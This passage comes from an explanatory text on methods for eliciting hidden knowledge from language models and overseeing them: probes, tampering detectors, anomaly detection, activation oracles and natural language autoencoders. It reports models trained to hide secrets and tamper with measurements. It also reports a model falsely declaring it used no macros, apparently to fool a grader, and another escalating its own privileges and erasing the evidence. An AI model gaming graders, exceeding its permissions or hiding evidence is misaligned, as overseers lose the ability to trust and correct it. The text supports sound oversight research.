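*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that features other than truth can also achieve zero CCS loss. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains an even number of letters, a probe has zero loss on every question if it outputs $p^+ = 1$ and $p^- = 0$ when the property holds and the reverse when it doesn't. The paper also proves, for a slightly corrected version of the loss, that one can turn any CCS probe into a classifier for an arbitrary property without changing its loss.

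Like the impossibility theorem about the weather reporter, this result shows only that the unwanted solution exists. A linear probe may be unable to count letters, and training may never find one that does. To see what happens in practice, Farquhar and colleagues randomly added the word "Banana" to half of a set of film reviews and "Shed" to the other half, then ran CCS on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights. The probes' accuracy on whether a review was positive fell to 50 per cent, which is chance. Many instead identified the added word every time, and these differed from the others only in their random starting weights.

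Opinions are more common in real data sets than stray words like "Banana". In a second experiment, each prompt included the view of a character, also called Alice, on whether the review was positive. CCS then predicted Alice's opinion, which the researchers had assigned at random, and did badly at predicting whether the review was positive. In a subtler version, the prompts described only Alice's general attitude, and almost half of the probes still learned her opinion about texts on companies. Such a probe is close to a human simulator, even though it was trained without human labels.

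Farquhar and colleagues conclude that CCS finds whatever feature is most prominent in the activations, and results from the quirky models offer some support for this. When Mallen and colleagues trained CCS on Alice's easy questions, it rarely repeated Bob's mistakes when the model output them, but it recovered 54 per cent of the gap, less than any of the supervised probes. When they trained it on all the questions, including Bob's hard ones, the share fell to 15 per cent, even though a method that needs no labels should benefit from the extra data. Including both Alice and Bob in the training data presumably gave the probe more prominent features to find.

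### Does the direction belong to the concept or to the prompt?

The original quirky experiments used one phrasing for each kind of question in both training and testing. When Mallen and colleagues mixed ten or more phrasings for one of the models, Mistral 7B, the share that CCS recovered fell from 67 per cent to about zero. The average over all methods fell from 63 to 41 per cent, though the best supervised probe fell only from 87 to 83 per cent.

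Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, examined the effect of phrasing much more closely, by studying whether language models represent that somebody is testing them. Researchers usually look for such a representation by averaging the activations for prompts that announce a test and subtracting the average for ordinary prompts. They treat the difference as the direction for "this is a test". Noël wrote six phrasings of each kind of prompt and combined them into 36 pairs, using the same tasks in every pair. This gave 36 directions that should represent the same thing.

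The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. Two directions computed from the same pair of phrasings on different halves of the tasks had a cosine of 0.9995. Two directions from different pairs had a cosine of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. More tasks would not have helped, because each direction was already very precise and the difference came from the wording.

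This can reverse a study's conclusion. Among four Qwen2.5 models of increasing size, larger models seemed to represent testing more clearly on 21 of the 36 pairs and less clearly on the other 15. Noël found that two published studies with opposite findings on this question both fell within that range. Even on a generous assumption about how much models differ, a fair comparison needs about nine phrasings, but researchers normally use one.

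Noël did not test truth probes, but there is reason to expect a similar problem with them, because researchers often build them with the same subtraction of averages, as Mallen and colleagues did for some of theirs. A truth probe that transfers from Alice to Bob under one phrasing may do worse under another, so an overseer would do well to test it on phrasings not used in its training.

### When every instrument can be wrong

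Alice's easy questions came with true answers, but people who train agents often have only measurements of the result, such as whether a program passed its tests. An agent that earns reward for good measurements may learn to tamper with them. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four data sets for studying this problem. Each example has several measurements of one outcome. In the trusted examples, every measurement is correct. The untrusted examples include fake positives, in which all the measurements are positive although the outcome did not happen. A detector has to separate these from the real positives without seeing the true outcome of any untrusted example.

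One data set represents the SmartVault as short Python programs. The vault is a list that contains an object called Diamond. A protector and a robber each run a few lines of code, and then three checks test whether the shiniest object in the vault has a shine of 5, whether the hardest has a hardness of 5, and whether the word "Diamond" appears when the program prints the vault's contents. In one fake positive, the robber removes the diamond, but all three checks still pass. A rock of the same hardness passes the second check, and the protector has rewritten the vault's code so that the other two always succeed.

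The other three data sets move away from the vault:

| Data set | Outcome | Measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | A fictional AI company manager reaches its profit target | What an auditor learns from the bank's website, from a call to the bank and from the transactions |
| Text properties | The last condition on a list applies to a text | Whether a revised version of the text contains positive emotions, predictions or a reference to a film |
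| Programs | A function does what its description asks | The results of 5 to 10 tests |

Testing programs is the example closest to everyday practice. A function that should add two numbers but instead doubles the first will pass the tests 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4.

### Four ways to catch a fake

Roger and colleagues first fine-tuned a language model to predict the measurements. They hoped that predicting them well would require the model to infer the real outcome, just as the SmartVault's predictor has to track the screen in front of the camera. They then tried several ways of extracting that outcome from the model.

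Their most successful method uses failed tampering. If a robber fools the shine check but not the hardness check, the measurements disagree, and people can see that something is wrong. About 3,000 of the 20,000 untrusted diamond examples in the training data contain such disagreements. The researchers trained a probe to distinguish these from trusted examples, whose measurements always agree, and then applied it to untrusted examples with three positive measurements. The method works if successful and failed tampering produce similar activations.

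What they call dirtiness probing trains a probe to tell trusted positives from untrusted ones, real and fake together. Both kinds of untrusted positive look unfamiliar, but the fakes may look more so. Another method starts from the fact that real and fake positives have the same measurements, so a probe that separates them must not depend on what the measurements show. If $\hat d$ is the direction of length 1 between the average activations of untrusted examples with all measurements positive and the average of the rest, the researchers replace the activations $z$ with

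$$z' = z - (z \cdot \hat d)\,\hat d$$

and train a probe on what is left, using trusted examples only. The last method retrains the model's overall verdict but leaves out the untrusted examples in which every measurement is positive, so that the model never learns to call a fake genuine.

On the diamonds, the probe for evidence of tampering had an AUROC of 0.93, so it ranked a real positive above a fake one 93 per cent of the time. Dirtiness probing reached 0.91 and the retrained verdict 0.89. The researchers also showed how to set a threshold without labels. When they aimed to let through 5 per cent of the fakes, the two best probes let through 3.8 and 3.5 per cent.

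As an ideal for comparison, Roger and colleagues trained a probe on the true outcomes. It is unclear how close the other methods came on diamonds and stories, because they write in their discussion that some methods almost matched this probe on both, but in their results that none came close on either. The results on the remaining data sets are clearer. The probe for evidence of tampering beat the simple baselines on text properties but did much worse than the probe trained on true outcomes, and on programs no method did better than the simplest baselines.

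That difference makes sense because inconsistent measurements in the vault almost always mean that somebody interfered, whereas code with an honest mistake will also pass some tests and fail others. The most successful method therefore has no distinctive sign of tampering to detect in the data set that most resembles real work.

It is also unclear what the model knew. When the researchers replaced Python's keywords and symbols with random letters, the model still predicted the measurements almost as well, with an AUROC of 0.94 instead of 0.96, and the detection scores changed little. They think the model relied mostly on patterns in the data and made little use of its knowledge of Python. If so, it may not have tracked the diamond as a programmer would. The tampering also came from a fixed set of templates, and none of the robbers had learned to avoid a detector, as an agent trained against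 one by reinforcement learning might.

### Flagging whatever looks unusual

An overseer might not need to know the truth, as long as it can tell when a model arrives at an answer in an unusual way. Christiano proposed this approach, which researchers call mechanistic anomaly detection, in 2022. Mallen and colleagues tried a simple form of it on the quirky models. For each of Alice's easy questions they listed the outputs of the probes at every layer. They calculated the average list $\mu$ and the matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how much the outputs vary and which of them rise and fall together. The detector's score for a new list $x$ is its distance from normal:

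$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x - \mu)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1} (x - \mu)}.$$

With a single probe, this score is the number of standard deviations from the average. With several probes, it also depends on how unusual the combination of outputs is. If the outputs at two neighbouring layers are usually both high or both low, a question that produces one high and one low output gets a large score, even though each output is ordinary by itself.

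The detector distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95 for the best types of probe. But every normal prompt contained the name "Alice" and all the others contained "Bob", so a detector could score very well just by detecting the absence of Alice's name, regardless of how the model processed the question.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) fixed this by using 16 names for each kind of behaviour. The detector learned what was normal from easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, and was then tested on hard questions with 12 new names. For Mistral 7B, the extra names did not improve detection on any task except one form of arithmetic, and they made it much worse on many tasks.

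The best detector in the new test had an average AUROC of 0.936 on Mistral 7B but only 0.791 on Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model. On Llama, the averages for all tasks except arithmetic were below 0.8, and many were close to chance. These scores come from a lenient version of the test, in which the detector has access to all the unlabelled test questions before it classifies them. Detectors that classified each question as it arrived did somewhat worse. The researchers conclude that no detector works across all models and tasks, and that the approach may be good enough for low-stakes uses but not for high-stakes ones.

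In their results, the best detector on Llama seems to have responded to the model being in Bob's mode rather than to the answer being false. Bob's rule often happens to give the correct answer, and the detector picked out Bob's questions slightly better when he was right (0.806) than when he was wrong (0.766). Knowing that the model is in Bob's mode is useful, but an overseer could not use the detector to find which of the answers were false.

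EleutherAI, the research group behind the quirky models, also published two shorter accounts of this work. Its researchers had hoped to improve detection by measuring how much changes to parts of the network would alter its answer, but the *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* reports that none of these methods consistently beat detectors that use only activations. *MAD Research Update 2* attributes the trouble with Llama to the average activations for Alice's prompts and Bob's, which are closer together in Llama than in Mistral. Yet Llama did learn to make Bob's mistakes. This is bad news for an overseer, because a model can behave quite differently in two situations while its activations change rather little.

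### A gap that nobody planted

In all of these experiments the researchers created the gap themselves, by training Bob to err or by writing code that fools the checks. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for hidden knowledge in three ordinary language models, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They asked each model roughly 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a certain book or who somebody is married to, and sampled 1,000 answers to each question.

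They define knowledge by ranking. Let $A$ be the set of correct answers to a question $q$, including different wordings of the same answer, and let $W$ be the set of plausible wrong ones. If $S(q, a)$ is a score for the answer $a$ that uses information from the model, the model's knowledge according to $S$ is the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

$$K = \frac{1}{|A|\,|W|} \sum_{a \in A} \sum_{w \in W} \mathbb{1}\big[S(q,a) > S(q,w)\big].$$

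Suppose the question is where the Empire State Building stands, and the candidates are "NYC", "New York City", "Chicago", "Boston" and "London". Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the three wrong ones gives six pairs. If "Chicago" scores higher than "NYC" but the correct answer scores higher in the other five pairs, $K$ is 5/6, or about 0.83.

An external score uses only the probabilities that the model assigns to words. Gekhman and colleagues tested three: the probability that the model produces the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that it responds "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. An internal score can also use the model's activations, and they used a linear probe for this. They define a model as having hidden knowledge if an internal score gives a clearly higher average $K$ than every external one.

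In all three models the probe measured more knowledge than any of the external scores, by 40 per cent on average. The difference was 57 per cent for Gemma but only 14 per cent for Llama, and the researchers do not know why the models differ so much. These percentages are relative, whereas the elicitation gap defined earlier is a subtraction, so a rise in $K$ from 0.50 to 0.70 would be 40 per cent here but 20 percentage points as an elicitation gap.

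Part of the gap may exist because the probe was trained on about 2,000 questions with labelled answers, while the external scores had no training. The probe never trained on the facts in the test, but it could have learned what correct answers to such questions tend to look like. The definition also requires the probe to beat every possible external score, and this comparison included only three.

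Still, for 9 per cent of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. An overseer who relied on the model's answers would conclude that the model did not know the correct answer.

Choosing the sampled answer that the probe scored highest gave 12 per cent more correct answers than taking the model's single most likely one. A further 40 per cent would have been possible if the model's samples had included the correct answers they missed. Gekhman and colleagues had to add those answers themselves, because a probe of this kind can only pick out a correct answer that is already among the samples.

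## Language models with planted secrets, and models trained to answer questions about activations

Gekhman and colleagues' probe needs candidate answers, which an overseer looking for a model's hidden knowledge rarely has. Researchers have therefore looked for methods that can answer open questions, and they test these methods on models with planted secrets. They train a model to use a fact without stating it, then check whether a person or another model can name the fact. They call the trained model a model organism because they gave it a known hidden trait, much as biologists breed mice with a known disease.

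### Three kinds of secret

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) planted three kinds of secret. Their Taboo models, built on Gemma 2 9B, each have one secret word, such as "gold" or "moon", and give hints to a user trying to guess it. The training conversations contained the hints but never the word, so each model had to infer it. A second group, also built on Gemma, learned to give advice suited to a woman (or, in other copies, a man) while denying that they know the user's gender. The third model, built on Llama 3.3 70B, receives an extra instruction in Base64, which encodes text as a string of letters and digits. It follows the instruction, such as to reply in Polish, without revealing it.

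A fair test needs a model that has the secret, since otherwise a reader could fail because there is no secret to find. Cywiński and colleagues checked that their models had the secrets by giving them tasks that require them. For example, a Taboo model asked to give hints about any word should give hints about its secret word. All three kinds of model did about as well as the original models did with the secret written into the prompt.

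The secret should also not be too easy to find in the activations. Training on a narrow topic can leave traces of that topic everywhere in a network, even when the model is doing something unrelated. In a first draft of the study, this made methods that read activations look unrealistically good on Taboo. The researchers then retrained the Taboo and gender models with ten times as much unrelated chat as secret-related material.

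The secret should also not be too easy to extract. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that a method's success on a model whose secret is easy to extract is weak evidence that the method would work on a more capable model.

### Finishing the model's sentence

In each trial, a small language model acted as the auditor. It was told what kind of secret to look for, received a given method's output, and made one guess. For the encoded instruction, it made five guesses and the best one counted.

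The most effective methods did not need the activations. One starts the model's reply with words such as "My secret is:" and lets the model continue. Another has the model write the user's next message, which works because its secrecy training mainly covered what it writes as the assistant. When the prompts asked directly for the secret, these methods succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time for the user's gender and the encoded instruction. They did much worse on Taboo, where training had strongly suppressed the English word. Asking for the word in another language as well improved the results notably.

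The researchers read the activations with the logit lens, the method that showed which move Leela would play if it stopped at an earlier layer. In a language model, it shows the most likely next words. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), an earlier paper from the same group, gives the example of a Taboo model whose secret word was "smile". While the model gave hints, the probability of "smile" rose sharply around layers 30 to 37, although the model never wrote the word. Cywiński and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders, networks that split activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once.

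When the models answered ordinary questions, both methods usually helped the auditor. The same information from the original models, which had no secret, generally did not help, so the signal must have come from the planted fact. But on prompts that asked for the secret, reading activations did worse than finishing the model's sentence, and on Taboo it barely worked. Cywiński and colleagues suggest that a model can refuse to answer without first retrieving the secret. An overseer may therefore need to read the activations while the model is using the fact.

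This is a poor result for activation reading, but the methods that did better only work on models that can write. A Sokoban agent can't be given the start of a sentence to complete. The secrets also came from a single round of training on written examples. Cywiński and colleagues warn that secrets learned through reinforcement learning may be spread more widely across the activations, which would make them harder to read.

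### Building a reader that takes questions

The logit lens produces a list of words that someone still has to interpret. In 2024 Pan and colleagues introduced LatentQA, in which a language model learns to take another model's activations as part of its prompt and answer questions about them. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained such models, which they call activation oracles, on a wider range of tasks, hoping they would answer questions unlike any in their training.

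An oracle starts out as a copy of the target, the model it will read. The researchers run the target on some text and record its activations $v_1, \dots, v_K$ at one layer, one vector for each of $K$ words or parts of words. They then give the oracle a prompt with the number of the layer, $K$ question marks as placeholders, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, they add the target's activations at the placeholders:

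$$h_i' = h_i + \|h_i\| \, \frac{v_i}{\|v_i\|},$$

where $h_i$ is the oracle's own activation vector at the $i$-th placeholder. The formula keeps the direction of $v_i$ but gives it the length of $h_i$. If $h_i$ has length 10 and $v_i$ has length 400, the target's vector shrinks to a fortieth of its size before the addition. Pan and colleagues had replaced $h_i$ instead of adding to it. When Karvonen and colleagues tried that after the second layer, the activations at the placeholders grew to 100,000 times their normal length during training.

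The oracle trains on about a million examples. In about 600,000, it receives the activations for some words in a text and predicts the words just before or after them. These examples can be made from any text without labels. Another 336,000 are yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement is true or a sentence is in the present tense. The remaining 64,000 come from LatentQA and concern the instructions that a model received before a conversation ("What is the assistant's tone?"). For a target model with 8 billion weights, training takes about ten hours on one high-end graphics processor.

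The oracles' training included no activations from models with planted secrets. Karvonen and colleagues applied the oracles to such models and asked one direct question about each secret. On Taboo, the oracle named the secret word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that read activations. For the encoded instruction, the figures were 59 and 52 per cent. The oracle identified the user's gender 97 per cent of the time. It matched or beat the best prompting methods on two of the three secrets.

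The oracles may have improved on the earlier methods partly because each oracle was a copy of a larger model and answered directly, whereas the earlier methods relied on a small auditor to interpret lists of words. The researchers also used prompts where they knew the secret to choose between two wordings of each question, which an overseer could not do in the same way.

In a test closer to the case of a hidden objective, the researchers trained six models to give bad advice about money, medicine or extreme sports, with ordinary chat making up half of the training data. They gave each trained model and its original version the same request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, then gave the oracle the difference between the two models' activations. A more capable language model used the oracle's descriptions to guess the subject of the training. These guesses scored 2 out of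 5 on average, the same as guesses made with an existing method that needed tuning for each task. A score of 2 means the guess named roughly the right topic but did not mention that the advice was bad.

Karvonen and colleagues doubt that a higher score was possible, because five of the six models behaved almost normally outside their topic. But all six had learned to give bad advice on that topic, and a description that even hinted at something wrong would have earned a 3. The oracle's descriptions seem to have conveyed the topic of the training without making clear that the training was harmful.

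### Reading the activations or guessing from the text?

A reader of activations can answer correctly without finding anything hidden. If the target has just processed the words "the United States" and someone asks about the currency, the reader only has to recover those words and answer from its own general knowledge. This is called text inversion, and a reader that relies on it resembles the human simulator.

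Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested whether earlier results could have come about in this way. They gave a model the text but no activations, and asked it six kinds of factual question that other researchers had used to evaluate such readers. With Llama 3.1 8B, a LatentQA reader and the text-only model were both right 64 per cent of the time. With Ministral, the text-only model was right 68 per cent of the time and the reader 61 per cent.

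They also trained a model to reconstruct the original text from the activations and had ordinary Llama answer from the reconstruction. This method did at least as well as the LatentQA reader on four of the six kinds of question and was 8 percentage points behind on the other two. Good scores on these questions are therefore no evidence that LatentQA readers do anything more than reconstruct the text, though the experiment does not prove that they work this way.

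A better test requires facts that are in the target's weights but not in its prompt. Li and colleagues invented people, wrote biographies of them, and trained a target on the biographies. The reader then received the target's activations for prompts about a person and had to answer questions such as where the person came from. In one version of the data, each person's country and tastes suited the name. In another, the researchers shuffled these details among the people, and in a third, they made up both the names and the details.

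The LatentQA reader named the country correctly 72 per cent of the time in the first version, 3 per cent in the second and never in the third. It got none of the six details right in the third version. With the shuffled data, its answers matched the original details better than those the target had learned. The reader had apparently recovered the name and produced details that would be likely for a person with that name.

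Li and colleagues then did the reverse, training the reader on the made-up people and using a target that had never encountered them. A faithful reader should have found nothing, but this one gave the "correct" answers 12 to 45 per cent of the time, depending on the detail. Each detail had at most ten possible answers, so chance might explain the lowest scores, but it is less likely to explain the 45 per cent on favourite foods.

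### What the oracles add to the text

Karvonen and colleagues built their own version of the shuffled data, in which a man called Ahmed Hassan might come from Italy and like jollof rice. The target received only "My name is" and a name. For three open models, their oracles named the right detail about 14 per cent of the time on average, compared with about 5 per cent for untrained copies of those models. For Claude Haiku 3.5, the figure was 35 per cent. The oracles had never trained on these people, so neither the prompt nor their general knowledge could have supplied the answers.

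The low scores may be partly due to the target models. The trained targets answered more than 80 per cent of open questions about the people correctly, but scored only about 55 per cent on yes-or-no questions, where guessing gives 50. In related data, Li and colleagues had found that even linear probes trained for the purpose reached only 25 per cent. If a target retrieves a person's favourite food only when asked in a familiar way, its activations for the name alone may hardly contain that fact. The model reading those activations would then fail because the fact isn't in them, although it is somewhere in the target's weights.

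Taboo also offers some protection against text inversion, as long as the activations are taken when the model is not giving hints. Otherwise, a reader that could reconstruct the hints might work out the word from them. Karvonen and colleagues took activations from prompts that demanded the word, to which the models gave harmless replies. The 21 per cent score is therefore better evidence of hidden knowledge than a higher score on questions about currencies would be.

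### A secret that the oracle learned to ignore

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that training an oracle on the model one wants to investigate can make the oracle worse, even though this seems a sensible way to teach it what that model's activations mean. They trained Taboo models on five secret words, an oracle for each of these models, and another oracle for the original model, which has no secret.

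For models that gave hints and had been trained only on Taboo, the oracle trained on the original model named the secret word 94 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for oracles trained on a model with a different secret and 35 per cent for those trained on a model with the same secret. An oracle trained on the activations of the "moon" model was therefore worse at finding "moon" than one that had not been trained on any Taboo model. All the oracles did worse on models trained to refuse rather than hint, and the differences between them were smaller.

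Probes could still decode the word from the oracle's activations, and Bersia and Gaintseva traced the omission to changes that training had made in the oracle's middle and later layers. Because each word belonged to its own set of models, they caution that their probes on the Taboo models may partly have been detecting which model the activations came from, and the same may be true of the probes inside the oracle. But the drop from 94 to 35 per cent does not depend on any probe.

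A plausible explanation is that traces of "moon" were present throughout the oracle's training while the questions were about other things, so it could ignore them without losing accuracy. If so, an overseer should prefer an oracle trained on an earlier version of the agent that did not yet have the secret. This works only if such a version exists and the overseer knows which one it is. If a trait develops gradually over millions of training steps, there may be no usable version without it.

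### Vague answers and better oracles

In 2026, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried the published oracles for Qwen3 on a range of safety tasks and struggled to get useful results, as they report in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*. According to the conference version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, the answers were often too vague to be wrong, and the oracles produced confident but made-up details when asked for specifics. Many apparent successes were paraphrases of nearby text, which is not surprising because the oracles had so much training in predicting nearby words. The researchers also found it very difficult to judge how well the oracles worked.

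Nanda and Karvonen both contributed to a reply, *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026), which argues that some of the bad results came from the scoring. When the researchers asked an oracle whether a model was being sycophantic, or telling the user what the user wanted to hear, it was right 50 per cent of the time, no better than chance. The oracle tended to answer "No" regardless. But it gave "Yes" a higher probability when the model was sycophantic, and by that measure its AUROC was 0.83. To use this signal, an overseer must decide how high the probability of "Yes" has to be to raise an alarm, and choosing that threshold well usually requires some cases with known answers.

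Bauer and colleagues also replaced the LatentQA training questions. They thought many of these were about details hard to retrieve from activations, which would teach an oracle to guess. For the new questions, they had another language model split the target's own step-by-step reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The question was meant to be hard to answer from the text of the first part, but the activations might contain the answer. On a new set of tests, where guessing scores 0, the new questions raised the oracle's score from 0.244 to 0.310. Further changes, such as reading five neighbouring layers at once, raised it to 0.435.

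Asking the same question repeatedly also helps filter out invented answers. Bauer and colleagues put each Taboo question to an oracle ten times and kept its answer only if at least eight of the ten agreed. Accuracy rose from 46.6 per cent without the filter to 94.3 per cent among the answers kept, but only 19.4 per cent of the questions passed. Out of 1,000 questions, the overseer would get 194 answers, about 183 of them right, compared with 466 right answers without the filter. The filter suits an overseer who would rather miss a secret than act on a false one, but for most overseers of a dangerous agent, missing a secret is worse.

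The researchers call the gains in capability marginal, and see more benefit in oracles that are less vague and easier to instruct. Extra training on narrow tasks never produced an oracle that beat a simple linear probe. They concede that in many cases, reading the target's written reasoning would have revealed as much. They expect oracles to be most useful for models that do a lot of work without writing it down, as an agent that only outputs moves usually does. They also expect natural language autoencoders to become a better starting point for training. These autoencoders learn to describe activations well enough for a second model to rebuild them.

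An oracle's performance still depends heavily on its training data. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* tested a more recent oracle on five safety evaluations and reports an average AUROC of 0.849. An oracle trained on a different mixture of data was much better at detecting reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a model's work is scored), with an AUROC of 0.950 compared with 0.808. It was worse on the other four evaluations, and its average was 0.817.

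### Does a model explain itself better than another model can?

Activation oracles usually begin as copies of their targets, but an overseer may well be a different model. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how much this difference matters. Their target was Llama 3.1 8B. They trained several models, including a copy of the target, to describe the kind of text that activates a given direction in the target's activation space.

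The known descriptions came from automated tools that look for what a feature's most active examples have in common. For features left out of training, a language model scored how closely each new description matched the known one. For ordinary activations, which have no known description, the test was whether another model could use the new description to predict where in a text the direction would be active. Both scores run up to 100:

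| Model that writes the description | Match with known description | Predictions for ordinary activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, the target itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, its predecessor | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, aligned first | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| No model: description of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |

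The much larger Llama explained the small Llama's activations less well than the small Llama did. On ordinary activations, which none of the models had trained on, both Qwen and the large Llama did worse than looking up the most similar feature. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues found something similar with LatentQA. When Llama read its own activations, it answered 79 per cent of the questions about currencies correctly, but Ministral, trained to read the same activations, answered none correctly.

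The second row of the table suggests that explaining a model's activations doesn't require special access to oneself. Llama 3 8B is a different model from the target but explains it just as well, presumably because the two represent things in much the same way. In the fifth row, the researchers first trained a simple conversion from the target's activations to the large model's, which closed much of the gap. A reader's success seems to depend on how closely its activations resemble the target's. Without that resemblance, the reader fails to decode the target's activations, and greater intelligence does not fix the problem.

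The "self" in these experiments is a copy of the target. Li, Guo and colleagues trained the copy to explain the target, which they left unchanged, so a separately trained overseer can have the same advantage if it starts from the agent's weights. In a second task, the explainer had to predict the result of activation patching. For example, the target might be given "Paris is the capital of" while the experimenters replace some of its activations with those for "Rome is the capital of", and the explainer has to predict whether the target's output changes, and to what. The target's copy again had an advantage over other models. The right answers come from running the experiment, so this training, unlike QUEEN's training in chess commentary, does not reward an explainer for what people find believable.

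A copy of a Sokoban or chess network cannot write explanations, however, because it has never learned a language. The overseer of such an agent has to be a different kind of model, and it needs some way to convert the agent's activations into its own. The result for the large Llama suggests training that conversion before asking for explanations, just as QUEEN first learned to read Leela's board.

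## Natural language autoencoders in audits of new models

An activation oracle answers questions, but an auditor who examines a new model before its release often doesn't know what to ask. When a model replies in Russian to a prompt written in English, few people would think to ask whether it has taken the user for a Russian speaker. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which needs no question. It turns an activation into a few short paragraphs of English, and researchers can train it without knowing what any activation represents. Anthropic, where Fraser-Taliente and Kantamneni work, has used NLAs to audit several of its Claude language models, which it trains partly by reinforcement learning.

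### From an activation to English and back

Both halves of an NLA start as copies of the target, the model under audit. The verbaliser receives a single activation vector $h$ at the place in its prompt where a word would normally go, and writes a description $z$. The reconstructor reads the description and outputs a vector $R(z)$, its estimate of the activation. It never receives $h$ itself or the text that the target was reading. Training tries to minimise

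$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|h - R(z)\|^2,$$

the average squared distance between the activation and the estimate.

The reconstructor $R$ learns to predict the original activation $h$ from its description $z$ by supervised learning. Gradients cannot pass through the verbaliser's choice of words, so the verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning instead. Each description earns a reward of $-\|h - R(z)\|^2$, which makes descriptions that lead to closer estimates more likely.

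Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar h\|^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the description and always output $\bar h$ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If always guessing the average gave an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error was 0.15, the FVE would be 0.7. The NLAs in the paper reach 0.6 to 0.8.

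The idea is that whatever the reconstructor gets right about a particular activation must have come from the description. A description has fewer than 500 tokens (words or parts of words), and the target has often read more than that, so the verbaliser cannot copy the whole text. It has to choose what best distinguishes this activation from others, which may include conclusions the target has reached but not written down.

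The loss doesn't require readable English, though, so the verbaliser and reconstructor could develop a private code. In some early runs the descriptions turned into garbled text while the FVE kept rising. To prevent this, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise many texts up to a certain word. They trained the verbaliser to write the summary from the target's activation at that word, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. This warm start alone gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. A penalty then kept the verbaliser's writing close to its learned style. When the researchers later paraphrased the finished descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French, the FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

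The method is therefore label-free only in the sense that nobody labels what each activation represents. The verbaliser is first trained to imitate another model's summaries of the text.

### Reasoning about a grader

A model that earns its reward from a grader can learn to predict what the grader will accept, as the evaluation simulator did at the weather station. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) report in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* that during the training of Claude Opus 4.8, researchers used NLAs to find cases in which the model appeared to reason about a grader, even though neither the prompts nor anything the model wrote mentioned grading.

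Bazzani and Mossing take this from Anthropic's system card, the safety report published with the model, and do not describe any independent check. An independent check would be needed because the verbaliser is also a language model, and it might mention a grader just because one is plausible in a training exercise, whether or not the target represented one.

A similar case involved an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, which was told to complete a task without macros (stored routines). It used one anyway and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to "True" at the top of its script. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the NLA descriptions presented the variable as a trick to mislead a grader, although the model wrote nothing of the kind. The script proves that the declaration was false, but not that the model had a grader in mind, since the same line could have been meant for a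 user.

Bazzani and Mossing mention another investigation, in which an early version of Mythos Preview found a way to give itself extra privileges on a computer and then removed the evidence. The act is on record, but here too the motive comes from the NLA's descriptions, which presented the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a controlled version with Claude Opus 4.6. A user asked for a random odd number between 0 and 100, but the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model always gave an odd number without the formula, but almost always gave an even number when it was included. The model never mentioned the reward in those answers, although it did appear in the autoencoder's descriptions.

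The researchers then edited the description of the activation at the end of the formula, replacing "reward" with "penalty". They ran both versions through the reconstructor, took the difference $\Delta = R(z_{\text{edited}}) - R(z)$, and added it to the model's activation at that point:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}.$$

After the edit about the penalty, the model chose odd numbers more often than it did after a random vector was added. This is better evidence than a similar experiment with a rhyming couplet, in which an edit from "rabbit" to "mouse" succeeded about half the time. That edit might simply have made the word "mouse" more likely, but the edit about the penalty contained no instruction to choose odd numbers.

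This experiment still differs from the Opus 4.8 cases because the formula was in the prompt, where any overseer could have read it. But it showed that the description picked out information that influenced the answer. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that the added vector may have acted like a sentence in the prompt announcing a penalty for even numbers. In that case, the state it changed could be a belief about the reward, a record of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs.

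### Two readings that other evidence confirmed

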